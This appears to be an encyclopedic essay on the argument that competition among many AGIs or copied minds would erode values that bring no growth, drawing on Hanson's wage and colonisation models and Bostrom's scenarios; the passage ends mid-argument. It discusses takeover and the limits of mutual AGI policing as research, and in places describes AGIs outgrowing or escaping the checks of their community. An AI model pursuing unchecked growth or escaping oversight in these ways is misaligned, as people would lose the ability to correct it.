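# Competitive selection and the erosion of values in a world of many AGIs

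## The case for many AGIs and the objection from selection

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all the work people can do. Writers on AGI disagree about whether one dominant system would be safer than many systems of similar strength. A common argument for having many is that each would restrain the others, roughly as rival states or firms do. According to the objection from selection, competition among them would do harm even if no AGI ever seized control. Systems that put all their resources into growth would displace those that use some for other things, until nothing remained that uses resources without bringing an advantage.

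### Many AGIs instead of one Friendly AI

The proposal to rely on many AGIs circulated between about 2000 and 2013 among AGI researchers and transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. It competed with a plan to build one system with the right goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the think tank Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) explains that human benefit is the top goal in his designs and that the system derives all its other goals from it. Yudkowsky later discussed designs whose Friendliness people could prove, mathematically or by very tight argument. He regarded a sudden jump in a system's abilities as the worst case, because it would leave the least time to correct errors.

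Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, doubted in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that anyone could supply such a proof. They thought it would probably need large advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long failed to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the system's physical surroundings, someone would have to formalise those too, and physics lacks a complete and consistent theory. So they looked for ways to make a good outcome more likely. One of their nine suggestions was a "mutually supportive community of AGIs" with similar ethics and roughly equal power, so that if one went wrong, the others could correct it.

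According to Goertzel and Pitt, community policing works better if members can inspect one another's minds, which favours designs that store knowledge in explicit, readable form. It also requires most members to behave well, and here they drew a comparison with BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs guard against users who download without contributing. In addition, no member may pull far ahead of the rest. They conceded that the community gives no protection against a "hard takeoff", in which one AGI multiplies its intelligence very quickly while its ethics shift. However, they thought a lone defector might struggle to subvert the resources of a large and similar-minded community before the others reacted.

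They credited the idea to a talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) argued that two AGIs in conflict would each make their own structure so complex that the other had to waste resources sensing and modelling it, a condition he called "Mutually Assured Distraction". Because both would waste resources, both would have a reason to prefer peace. He added that posing a hard problem takes less effort than solving one (assuming P≠NP), so some weaker entities could survive alongside stronger ones. His argument supports peace among unequal powers but does not establish what they would do with their resources once at peace.

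J. Storrs Hall made a fuller case for a world of many AIs in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Hall expected companies and armed forces to build the first AIs for their own purposes, so the AIs' goals would vary widely and some would be selfish or worse. He thought it would take roughly a decade to get from the first general, self-improving AIs to AIs significantly more capable than people, and that no single group would control events during that time. He based his hope for that decade on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. Programs that cooperated with other cooperators did well. Hall argued that AIs could cooperate this way more reliably than people can, because they could track the conduct of far more partners, publish their own code as a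 guarantee of honesty, and expect to live long enough to face the consequences of any misdeed.

### Selection, fitness and the Malthusian outcome

Hall also conceded the objection's central premise, that "the dynamics of evolution will apply to AIs" whether or not people want them to. Software replicates much faster than any animal. In the long run, he expected almost all AIs to have some motive that results in more AIs like them, even if it is only a motive to be useful, so that customers buy more copies.

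Selection is the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of a population. It can happen without biology and without anyone intending it. Fitness is how fast a type of agent multiplies or gains resources in a given environment, and is not a measure of merit. If customers pay for cheap answers and cannot tell good ones from bad, a careless system that is cheap to run has higher fitness than a careful one that is expensive to run. The ranking could reverse in a different market.

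The Malthusian outcome, named after the economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), is a state in which population has grown until average income equals the cost of staying alive or, for software, the cost of running. Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population. Output has done so in much of the world over the past two centuries, partly because humans take years to grow up and many want few children. These limits may not apply to software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimated that a population of digital minds could double in days.

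A hypothetical example shows how fast income per AGI could fall. Suppose 100 AGIs share an income ten times what they need to pay for their hardware and power. Output doubles every year, far faster than any economy has managed, but the AGIs copy themselves and double in number every month. Income per AGI then drops by almost half each month and only covers hardware and power in less than four months. From that point, an AGI that spends anything on purposes other than earning income cannot pay its running costs.

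### The objection step by step

Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the objection in their survey, noting that a slow arrival of AGI might be as bad as a sudden one, because it would allow several AGIs to compete, and those "least burdened with goals such as 'respect human values'" could prevail. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents vary in how much of their resources they spend on growth and how much on other things.
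2. Copies and successors inherit the difference.
3. Resources are finite, so that sooner or later one agent's growth comes at the expense of another's.
4. Nothing stops the fastest growers: no law, agreement or stronger power holds them back.
5. Therefore values that cost resources and bring no growth in return shrink, and in the end may disappear.

The argument does not require any agent to change its values. An AGI that cares about music can keep caring about it for as long as it lasts, while the population around it fills up with AGIs that do not. Agents might also give up habits that put them at a disadvantage, which would speed the process, but the conclusion does not depend on this.

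The conclusion covers only values that leave an AGI worse off in competition. Hall asked which good traits an AI would keep through repeated self-improvement, and his list included knowledge of economics and game theory, trustworthiness, and enlightened self-interest. All of these help their owner to prosper, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. An honest AGI finds trading partners, for example, so competition may well preserve honesty. Axelrod's tournaments support Hall on such traits, but not on traits such as spending on people who have nothing to trade. Hall did argue that trade between AIs and people would stay profitable for both, however productive the AIs became. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that the gains from trade need not cover the cost of survival. They cited the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer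 than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage was too low to pay for its feed.

Mutual policing has a similar gap. Goertzel and Pitt imagined a community that reacts when a member goes "off the rails", but an AGI that reinvests slightly more than its neighbours every year breaks no rule, so the others have nothing to correct. Policing also uses resources, and members that leave it to others can grow faster. Without some way to share the burden, selection would therefore also work against the members that do the policing.

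### A worked example

Take two groups of AGIs that start with equal resources and earn the same return of 10% a year. The first group reinvests all of its gains and grows 10% a year. The second spends a fifth of its gains on what it values, whether that is art, research with no use or help for the poor, and grows 8% a year. After *t* years the second group's share of the total is

1.08^*t* / (1.08^*t* + 1.10^*t*).

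| Years | Share of the group that spends a fifth of its gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | about 14% |
| 250 | about 1% |

Nobody has attacked or cheated anyone. The second group has grown richer, holding about 2,200 times its starting wealth after 100 years. While total wealth can keep growing, the second group loses only relative position. It has less influence over the world and would fare worse in any later fight, but it spends more on its values each year than the year before.

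The limit on resources changes this. Growth of 10% a year for 250 years would multiply the first group's holdings about 22 billion times, and no economy on one planet could supply that. At some point the total stops growing or grows very slowly. If the first group still tries to expand, it has to outbid the second for land, energy and computing hardware that already have a use. The second group's holdings then shrink along with its share, and its spending on its values falls in absolute terms too.

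How long this takes depends on what share of its gains a group spends on its values. A group that spent only a hundredth would grow 9.9% a year and would need about 5,000 years, not 250, to fall to a 1% share. Values that take up so little of a group's gains can therefore last a very long time in a world that grows at human speed, but software might grow faster. If each round of 10% growth took a day instead of a year, the group that spends a fifth would fall to a 1% share in a little over eight months.

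The example also makes three assumptions that favor the objection: the second group never adjusts its spending as it falls behind, its spending never earns anything back, and no one joins it from the other group. Several of the replies to the objection amount to rejecting one of these assumptions.

### Other worries about AGI

Most early writing on AGI risk concerned takeover, in which a single system gains so much power so quickly that nobody can stop it. A balance of power among many AGIs addresses that danger, at least if none of them gets far ahead of the others. The objection from selection applies even when the balance holds, because the AGIs still compete with one another.

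Badly specified goals are a fault of design. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, which alters people's brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy. The argument from selection applies even if designers make no such mistake, because AGIs that start with exactly the intended values can still lose ground when acting on those values takes resources. Careless design could make this problem worse by giving selection more variation to work on. Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out that a community of AGIs policing one another is little use if most of them have flawed goals.

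The loss of human jobs is another separate issue. AGIs could take over all paid work while people kept their property and lived well on the income from it. Selection would then act on the owners. As in the worked example, owners who lived off their returns would lose share of total wealth to those who reinvested them, whether the owners were people, companies or AGIs.

### Where the replies aim

The replies to the objection deny different premises. One reply is that patient agents can match ruthless ones. An AGI with good values can invest as heavily as any rival now and spend on its values after the competition ends. If all the well-meaning agents do this, the difference in spending that premise 1 requires disappears during the competition.

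Reliable copying also bears on premise 1. If the first AGIs share good values and every copy is exact, no ruthless variant arises for selection to favour. But if some AGIs are ruthless from the start, exact copying does not help, because they will copy themselves just as faithfully. Premise 2 then holds more firmly than it does for living things.

One objection to premises 2 and 4 is that people could breed AI systems. If people rewrite each new generation to suit themselves, a system's drive to expand does not automatically pass to its successors. People can also refuse to copy systems they dislike. Selection continues, but it favors the systems that people choose to copy.

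Compound growth makes premise 3 hard to deny in the long run. Someone could still argue that new resources, such as those in space, would delay the limit long enough to arrange something better.

Regulation, agreements among the competitors, and a singleton are all aimed at premise 4. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, and it could forbid ruinous growth everywhere at once. A community of AGIs could in principle do the same by capping its members' growth, but it would need a rule about growth and the means to enforce it on every member. That is much more than Goertzel and Pitt's plan to correct the occasional rogue.

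Other writers accept the premises but dispute how bad the result would be. They argue that life at subsistence can still be worth living, or that competition would preserve more of value than its critics suppose.

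## Robin Hanson's models of copying and expansion, 1994 to 2008

The economist Robin Hanson worked out most of the objection's steps in the 1990s, in two models built for other purposes. One describes wages in an economy where anyone can copy a trained mind, and the other describes settlers spreading from star to star. In both, the agents most willing to put everything into growth determine the conditions the others face, even if they start as a tiny minority.

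### Copied minds and the wage

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that people might learn to copy a human mind before they could program one from scratch. An upload (or emulation) is a working copy of a human mind run on a computer. Engineers could in principle make one by scanning a brain and modelling each small part. They would not need to understand how the whole brain works, just as programmers can move old software to a new machine without rewriting it. Once one upload exists, a factory can make more as fast as it can build the hardware, and each starts work as a trained adult.

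Hanson asked who would pay for these copies and who would try to stop them. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether more people like her exist.

1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original keeps her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy starts from scratch. She agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. This step assumes that the copy can find work as a lawyer.
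2. If wages are well above that minimum, nobody has to make the copy a gift. It can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. This assumes that lenders can make uploads repay. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse credit to any upload if another copy of the same person had defaulted on purpose.
3. Every copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down. Copying continues as long as the wage exceeds the minimum. This assumes that nobody forcibly prevents it and that demand for legal work does not keep up.
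4. Most uploads may refuse to copy themselves on these terms. That makes no difference if a few accept, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. The wage falls to about the lowest that any one of them will take, and many of the remaining contract lawyers are copies of that one person.

In trades where no upload has training, a copy can borrow to learn the job, so wages fall there too, only more slowly.

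The floor in this version is the lowest wage a capable upload will accept, which could be well above the cost of running her. A later paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ties the floor to the cost of the computer by replacing the lawyer's choice with an investor's. Machines in this model can do any job a person can. Investors buy another machine worker whenever its wage would more than cover the cost of owning the computer it runs on, and they stop when the two are equal. Let *P* be the price of a computer able to do one worker's job, *I* the yearly interest rate and *d* the yearly rate at which such computers lose value as newer ones get cheaper. Then

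wage = *P* × (*I* + *d*).

Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 35%. At an interest rate of 10%, a computer that costs $10,000 then has to bring in about $4,500 a year. A person competing for the same work would earn no more than that, and two years later the wage would have halved. (The model leaves out electricity and repairs, which would raise the floor a little.)

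With parameters that Hanson called conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. Income per mind still falls, because the number of minds grows even faster. People who own a steady share of the capital get richer, and human wages can also rise if buyers especially value being served by a human.

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, but in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson explained why this might change. He pictured human tasks as a landscape, with the sea rising over it as machines improve. Machines take over the tasks under water and make the tasks still on dry land more valuable, as car factories did for car design. Once the water covers everything, there are no human tasks left to become more valuable.

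Economists have since reached similar results for AGI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work, which is what that computing power could earn elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* agrees about the long run, but argues that wages would hold up if innovation raised each worker's output faster than extra AGIs lowered it, or if factories, land and energy all expanded in step with the number of workers. According to the essay, innovation could plausibly keep up for some years but would probably run into physical limits, and land is hard to expand. The essay puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

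### From low wages to different values

Hanson's 1994 essay treated the effect on values as a separate step. In the essay, the number of uploads could stop growing at one of two limits. The first is a "values limit", where almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. If growth didn't stop there, it would stop at a "subsistence limit", where a lower standard of living would reduce an upload's productivity so much that it could no longer pay even for that lower standard.

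Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence, so the values limit would hold if values stayed fixed. Hanson expected it to fail, because at low wages only those willing to accept them make new copies, and the copies share their outlook. Similar selection could happen among ordinary people. Hanson gave the example of the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that has averaged nine children per family for a century. But the human world now changes too fast for selection to catch up. Selection could keep pace among uploads, because they multiply so quickly and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child does. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay.

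Hanson did not think selection would favor poverty for its own sake. Uploads who copied themselves wildly because they liked having many copies would become numerous for a while, then lose out, since they would spend on copies that did not earn enough. In the long run the winners would be those who got the highest return on all their spending, whether on copies, new skills or leisure. Rest that makes a worker more productive would therefore survive, while "frills" that do not pay for themselves would disappear. He thought the desire to raise children might be the hardest value to change, but that children would be a poor investment when copying an adult is so much cheaper. Fear of death would also be a handicap, because an upload that does not mind making a copy that will probably run out of money and lose its hardware can take profitable gambles that others refuse.

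Hanson had already reached the conclusion of the objection to many AGIs, but he did not present it as a disaster. He thought a hard life could still be a good one, and he advised governments to tax copying and compensate the losers rather than ban it. A ban in one country would only delay the outcome until another country developed uploads, and copying might continue in secret even under a world government.

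The weakest part of the argument is the assumption in step 4 that the willing copiers cannot act together. Hanson noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many more to make, to control the price of its labor. A company that owned every copy of an AGI could likewise limit the number of copies to keep the price up, but only until a competitor offered something equivalent. The wage argument would then apply again.

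### Seeds, oases and the speed of the frontier

Hanson's second model came out of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers disagreed about whether advanced civilisations would spread through the galaxy, and Hanson thought they were relying on intuitions about society. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, leaving the galaxy to the least aggressive ones. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to predict settlers' behaviour without knowing what they wanted.

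In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony by using the resources there, and the colony then launches seeds of its own. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. An empty oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because nobody can enforce a claim to it in advance. Three quantities describe a colony's strategy:

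- *x* is the distance a seed travels from the oasis that launched it to the one where it lands.
- *T* is the time per generation, from the landing of one seed to the landing of the seeds its colony sends out. It includes the time spent growing at the oasis as well as the flight.
- *G* is the number of descendants per generation, meaning the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region.

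*G* equals *N*/*A*, where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, *G* is 10. A line of descent moves outward at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

Almost every oasis ahead of the front is empty, so each surviving seed finds a home. A line with *G* below 1 shrinks every generation and dies out, however fast it moves. If the colonies at the front have *G* above 1, they have more descendants than they need to replace themselves, and one of them could give up some descendants for speed. It could reduce *T* by launching a little earlier with fewer seeds, or increase *x* by sending its seeds a little farther and losing more of them. As long as its *G* stays above 1, its descendants will multiply, pull ahead of the others and become the new front.

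This can happen again and again, until no faster strategy exists that still replaces itself. A stable frontier therefore consists of colonists who

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

At that point they have no surplus descendants left to give up to travel faster, so *G* is exactly 1 and *N* equals *A*. On average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another. The colony that launched 1,000 seeds could have launched sooner, when it had the resources for only 100.

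For example, two lines of colonies might both send out seeds that jump 50 light years. One line jumps every 200 years, while the other jumps every 300 because its colonists spend a century at each oasis on their own goals.

| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (light years per year) | 0.25 | about 0.17 |
| Jumps completed after 10,000 years | 50 | 33 |
| Distance after 10,000 years (light years) | 2,500 | 1,650 |

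The second line is 850 light years behind, and the descendants of the first have had first choice of the oases on the way. A shorter pause only delays this. If the second line paused for one extra year per generation instead of 100, it would still be three jumps behind after 100,000 years.

A lineage can sometimes wait without falling behind. Hanson found that if the danger per light year is constant, colonists at the front do not launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow, because a colony that launches too early has too few seeds. Behind the front, once the colonization wave has settled into a steady shape, colonists have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

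The model also bears on the hope that resources in space would delay the point at which one agent's growth comes at another's expense. Settlers in the model constantly find new resources, but they have to race each other for them. In the mailing-list post *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) explained that the race "burns" the resources that let a seed grow quickly into a launch site. Settlers at the front leave behind anything slower to exploit, because stopping to use it would make them fall behind. Slower waves might use the rest later.

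### What the frontier model assumes

Hanson was explicit that his results depend on several assumptions.

- **Varied or mutable values.** Colonists must differ in what they want, or be able to change, so that someone tries the faster strategy. The number can be small. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expected some descendants to settle the stars even if most preferred to stay at home.
- **Autonomous colonies.** Each colony must be free to act on its own values.
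- **Enough time.** The wave must travel for many generations before it meets another wave from elsewhere.
- **Unchanging technology.** If invention continued, settlers who had fallen behind could build faster ships and overtake the front. Hanson thought invention would eventually stop, once engineers had explored most of the possible designs.
- **No property in empty oases.** If settlers could reserve an oasis, they would not have to hurry to it.

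Within a week of Hanson's announcement, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned the assumption about property on the same mailing list. He suggested that nearby colonists could enforce the rules by attacking the descendants of anyone who broke them. Hanson replied on 23 March 1998 that the resources needed to catch such settlers rise roughly exponentially with their lead, and that those who stay ahead may not care about their reputation among the colonists behind them. Dai then argued that large stretches of the frontier might belong to colonists of common descent who respect one another's claims. The pressure for speed would then apply only at the borders between these regions, and the interiors might be left almost alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

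Dai's objection therefore remained open. Hanson had also given a practical reason for leaving property out, which was that selection alone could then predict how colonists behave. If colonists had property, their behavior would depend on what they want. This affects the argument about AGIs, because if even partial property rights would make colonists' values matter again, the model describes the worst case and is little help in judging how bad a mixed case would be.

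Selection also depends on the length of each jump. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, pointed out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so they go through many generations and selection has a long time to act. Probes that flew directly to distant galaxies would go through only a few. Sandberg also calculated that powering even a very fast expansion would take a tiny part of the resources within reach, so the race need not use up much. But he warned that settlers lose the ability to enforce agreements over large distances and could waste a great deal if they had not set good rules before losing contact. Hanson's conclusion thus depends partly on whether a seed can survive a very long flight. It also assumes that colonists with other goals pursue those goals along the way. Critics later replied that such colonists could expand as fast as the fastest settlers and pursue their other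 goals afterward.

### Coordination in a crucial era

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter about life a million years from now, Hanson (2008) returned to the model. He added the assumption that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage, which rules out Sandberg's kind of expansion. He also said more about when the argument fails, writing that whether the fastest settlers win depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behavior "during a crucial era".

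At one extreme, Hanson imagined a strong central government that lasts a million years and gives nearly all colonists the same personality. Each colonist would also work to prevent any deviation in neighbors, descendants and future selves. Settlement would be slow if that personality preferred it to be. At the other extreme, descendants coordinate no better than wild plants and animals, and selection determines the outcome. People today are somewhere between the two, with markets and governments but no strong government of the whole planet.

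The crucial era starts when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. As long as wealth and technology near Earth grow quickly, the home region can send a richer and better equipped force to overrun any colonists who break away. Reprisals become harder as growth and invention slow down, because ships sent later are no longer better. Long-range weapons also become easier to dodge as the distance increases. Once enough colonists of different kinds are far enough away and moving fast enough, the center can no longer influence them with threats or rewards, so a singleton that formed after this point would be too late to govern the frontier.

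In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković called Hanson's scenario almost a "reductio ad absurdum for expansionism". He was optimistic, arguing that because people can see the problem coming, advanced civilisations would probably commit early to a different path. Hanson's account of the crucial era supports acting early. Foresight gives civilisations a motive to commit, but in Hanson's model a few colonists who decline are enough to start the race, so the commitment would need some way to bind everyone.

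Hanson claimed only a 5% or greater chance that his scenario's assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and his colleagues used the same selection argument for a theory of fast-expanding alien civilisations, and allowed that any one civilisation might have only a tiny chance of expanding in this way. A tiny chance is enough for a theory about a universe with many civilisations, but it is weaker support for a forecast about one.

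### Colonists who stay behind

Most settled space will eventually be far behind the front, so the values of the settlers there matter more for the overall result than those of the leaders. In the 1998 paper, Hanson assumed that colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front, leaving a nearly empty region behind them, much as a wildfire burns the kindling and spares the thick trunks. A reader of the mailing list objected that mutation would produce "squatters" who settled down instead. Hanson replied in April 1998 that this sounded plausible but he had not modelled it.

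The 2008 chapter revised this account, arguing that a line of colonists can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources behind at an oasis. The few who remain there can give up the race and develop the oasis. Even if settlers remain at only a few oases, they can later send seeds to deserted ones nearby, and before long almost the whole region is inhabited. These settlers are also hard to remove, because travel between stars takes so many resources that invaders would use more in conquering even a moderately developed oasis than they could gain from it.

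Who lives in a region long after the front has passed therefore depends on which frontier colonists left people behind and what those people were like. Competition at the front selects only weakly against leaving people behind. Hanson concluded that the habits of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary", shaped by accidental variation in colonists' behavior. On this account, ruthless colonists at the front could leave almost any kind of society behind them, including one that devotes resources freely to things that bring no growth.

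The settled oases in Hanson's own model are a large exception to the claim that competition removes whatever gives no competitive advantage. The exception depends heavily on defense having the advantage, since settlers who could not hold their oases would have to compete again. The settlers would also inherit only what the race had left, without the resources that support fast growth. Hanson thought that selection among the settled oases might eventually favor some ways of staying put over others, but he left that question outside the chapter.

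## Bostrom's 2004 argument that competition could remove what people value

Hanson explained how competition could remove habits that put their holders at a disadvantage, but he did not think the result had to be bad. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that it could be an existential disaster, in the same class as human extinction. He circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May 2001, and thanked Hanson and Wei Dai for their comments when he published it. He had outlined the argument in eleven steps in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he called such an outcome a "whimper", meaning that humanity's potential is lost gradually rather than in a sudden catastrophe.

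### The Panglossian view

Bostrom argued against a kind of optimism that he named after Doctor Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that all is for the best. On the Panglossian view, people can trust evolution to keep going in a good direction because its results so far have been good. It started with simple replicators and produced consciousness, language and reason, and cultural and technological change has since brought longer lives and greater wealth.

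The first of Bostrom's two objections is that past progress may have been luck, and that an observation selection effect would hide this from us. Such an effect arises when only observers in unusual circumstances can receive the evidence. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. All observers would then live on the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they cannot tell from the record whether success is rare or common.

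*Existential Risks* adds the condition that there must be enough planets to make observers likely somewhere. If life had begun on only ten planets, with one chance in 1,000 of producing observers on each, the chance that any observers would exist would be about 1%. Our existence would then be evidence that the odds were better than that. With 10,000 planets, observers would be almost certain to exist somewhere, so our existence would be little evidence about the odds. In that case, the past record is not evidence that life's prospects are good, but the selection effect is no reason to think they are poor.

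The second objection, which takes up the rest of the essay, is that progress may stop even if it was nearly inevitable until now. Selection favored consciousness and play under past conditions, but conditions change. Bostrom asked whether evolution could keep producing more complex and capable beings while everything people care about disappeared. He set aside wars, asteroids and other sudden disasters, as well as cases in which life becomes simpler.

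### Uploads that outsource their minds

Bostrom called his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". It begins with uploads and proceeds in small steps, each of which makes economic sense.

1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Engineers learn to separate mental functions such as arithmetic and language into modules, and to connect modules taken from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardize.
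4. Uploads stop doing things that a specialist module does better. They buy in arithmetic, then language, and eventually hire an executive module to read their goals and manage their affairs.
5. Some uploads prefer to keep most of their functions, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient and lose out over time.
6. The economy ends up consisting of modules and huge networks of modules. Some are far more intelligent than anything alive today, but none of them is conscious.

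Bostrom described the result as "an uninhabited society". He thought a mind on a silicon processor could matter as much as a biological one, so he did not object to machines replacing biological humans. The disaster would be that these machines had no such minds, so nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth they produced.

The last step is the most doubtful. Bostrom supported it with examples of things that people already treat as having no welfare of their own. A company contains conscious employees, but few people think the company itself feels pleasure or pain. Likewise, a neurosurgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. Structures much larger or smaller than a human mind might therefore do useful work without being conscious.

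This matters only if such structures outperform whole minds. Bostrom conceded that they might not. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Standardization would then fail, and something like a human mind would remain the most efficient unit. But he saw no good reason to be confident of this. Brains evolved under tight limits, because nobody could copy their parts or join them to other brains by fast connections. Without those limits, the best design might be very different, though it could still be conscious. Many philosophers believe that any system with the right organization is conscious, and they have not settled whether a trading network of modules would qualify.

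It is also unclear why uploads who value consciousness would give it up. McCluskey (2017), in *ems evolve*, distinguished two cases. In the first, something people value disappears in a single step that everyone can identify. People who take that step probably do not care much about what they are losing, unless the loss is real but hard to measure, such as a loss of life satisfaction. McCluskey thought it possible that the introduction of farming, or the industrial revolution, lowered life satisfaction more or less permanently, and that only unusual global coordination could have prevented this.

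In the second case, the loss happens through millions of tiny trades. McCluskey imagined giving up a millionth of the features he cares about in return for twice as much of all the others. Each trade looks attractive, but someone who keeps accepting them may end up with almost nothing they care about. He thought this case was close to Bostrom's first scenario and harder to deal with, because people's own incentives would encourage them to make the trades.

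### Conscious workers who only work

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", everyone stays conscious but no longer does anything for its own sake, such as joking, playing games, making art, falling in love or spending time with friends. People enjoy these activities because the enjoyment helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom asked why anyone should expect it to keep doing so. The fittest workers of the future might do nothing but repetitive labor "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

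This scenario requires weaker assumptions than the first. It can occur even if whole minds remain the most efficient workers and consciousness is essential to their work, as long as an hour spent on friendship or music earns less than another hour of work.

Bostrom called agents who keep both consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing. In the first scenario they lose to systems that are not conscious, and in the second they lose to conscious workers who never stop working.

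McCluskey was not very worried about the second scenario, because he thought people could design minds to enjoy work. That would remove the suffering, but the workers would still have no friends and make no art, so it answers Bostrom only if the workers' feelings are all that matters. McCluskey also expected the work to run out eventually, once all the nearby matter was in its most efficient form and the best set of probes was on its way to other galaxies. Everyone left behind could then devote their resources to fun.

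But competition could still select against valuing fun. McCluskey himself pointed out that a mind needs resources to store the instructions for valuing fun. The amount is tiny, but every copy needs it. Suppose this reduces a mind's rate of copying by one part in a million per round. After a million rounds, the number of minds that value fun, relative to their rivals, would fall to about 37% of its original level. After ten million, it would fall to less than one part in 20,000.

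### Evolutionary disequilibrium

People today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Bostrom noted that anyone who wanted that would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity. Most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He called this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved before birth control and the welfare state and have not adapted to them.

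If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expected the gap to close. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, or a culture that favored large families might spread faster than any gene. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, went further and predicted that with enough selection our descendants would know explicitly that they simply value having more descendants, because one general goal is a better guide in varied surroundings than many separate desires. Government might not prevent this, because if a world democracy decided who could reproduce, selection would favor people who were good at influencing it. Hanson later added that maximizing reproduction might also serve other values under some conditions, but that those conditions might be hard to maintain.

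The evidence from human populations is mixed. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) lists "adaptive lag", which is essentially Bostrom's explanation, as one of several evolutionary accounts of small families. Another is that parents in wage economies have fewer children so that they can invest more in each child's skills. Selection is still occurring, however. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) studied about 410,000 British people and found that genetic scores that predict higher earnings and more education also predict fewer children. But genes may account for little of the variation in family size. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15%.

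Researchers also disagree about whether large families will eventually reverse the fall in birth rates. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, assumed that fertility is 30% heritable. According to Hanson's summary in *How Long Will Population Fall*, they projected that fertility would start to rise again around 2060 and reach 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 if it were not heritable.

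Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, replied that children often do not follow their parents. Let *F* be the average number of daughters born to a woman in a high-fertility group, and *p* the share of those daughters who also go on to have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

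*p* × *F* < 1.

If each woman has 1.2 daughters and 80% of them follow their mothers, each woman has only 0.96 daughters who follow her, and the group slowly dies out. Arenberg and colleagues also found that fertility was falling in 46 of the 48 countries they examined. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reached the opposite result with a model in which parents work to pass on their traditions. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them become a larger share of the population until the total population grows.

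This uncertainty is much smaller for software that can copy itself. An upload that copies itself once becomes two, so *F* is 2, and if the copies are exact, *p* is close to 1. More than half of each generation would have to stop copying themselves before the lineage shrank. Bostrom's argument could therefore hold for uploads even if he is wrong about future human birth rates. He added that a welfare program would soon go bankrupt if it guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying.

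Settling space would not solve the problem. Settlers who spread out at the speed of light for *t* years can reach a sphere whose volume grows in proportion to *t*³, and the volume they add each year grows in proportion to *t*². If resources are spread evenly, the total therefore grows at a yearly rate of

3/*t*.

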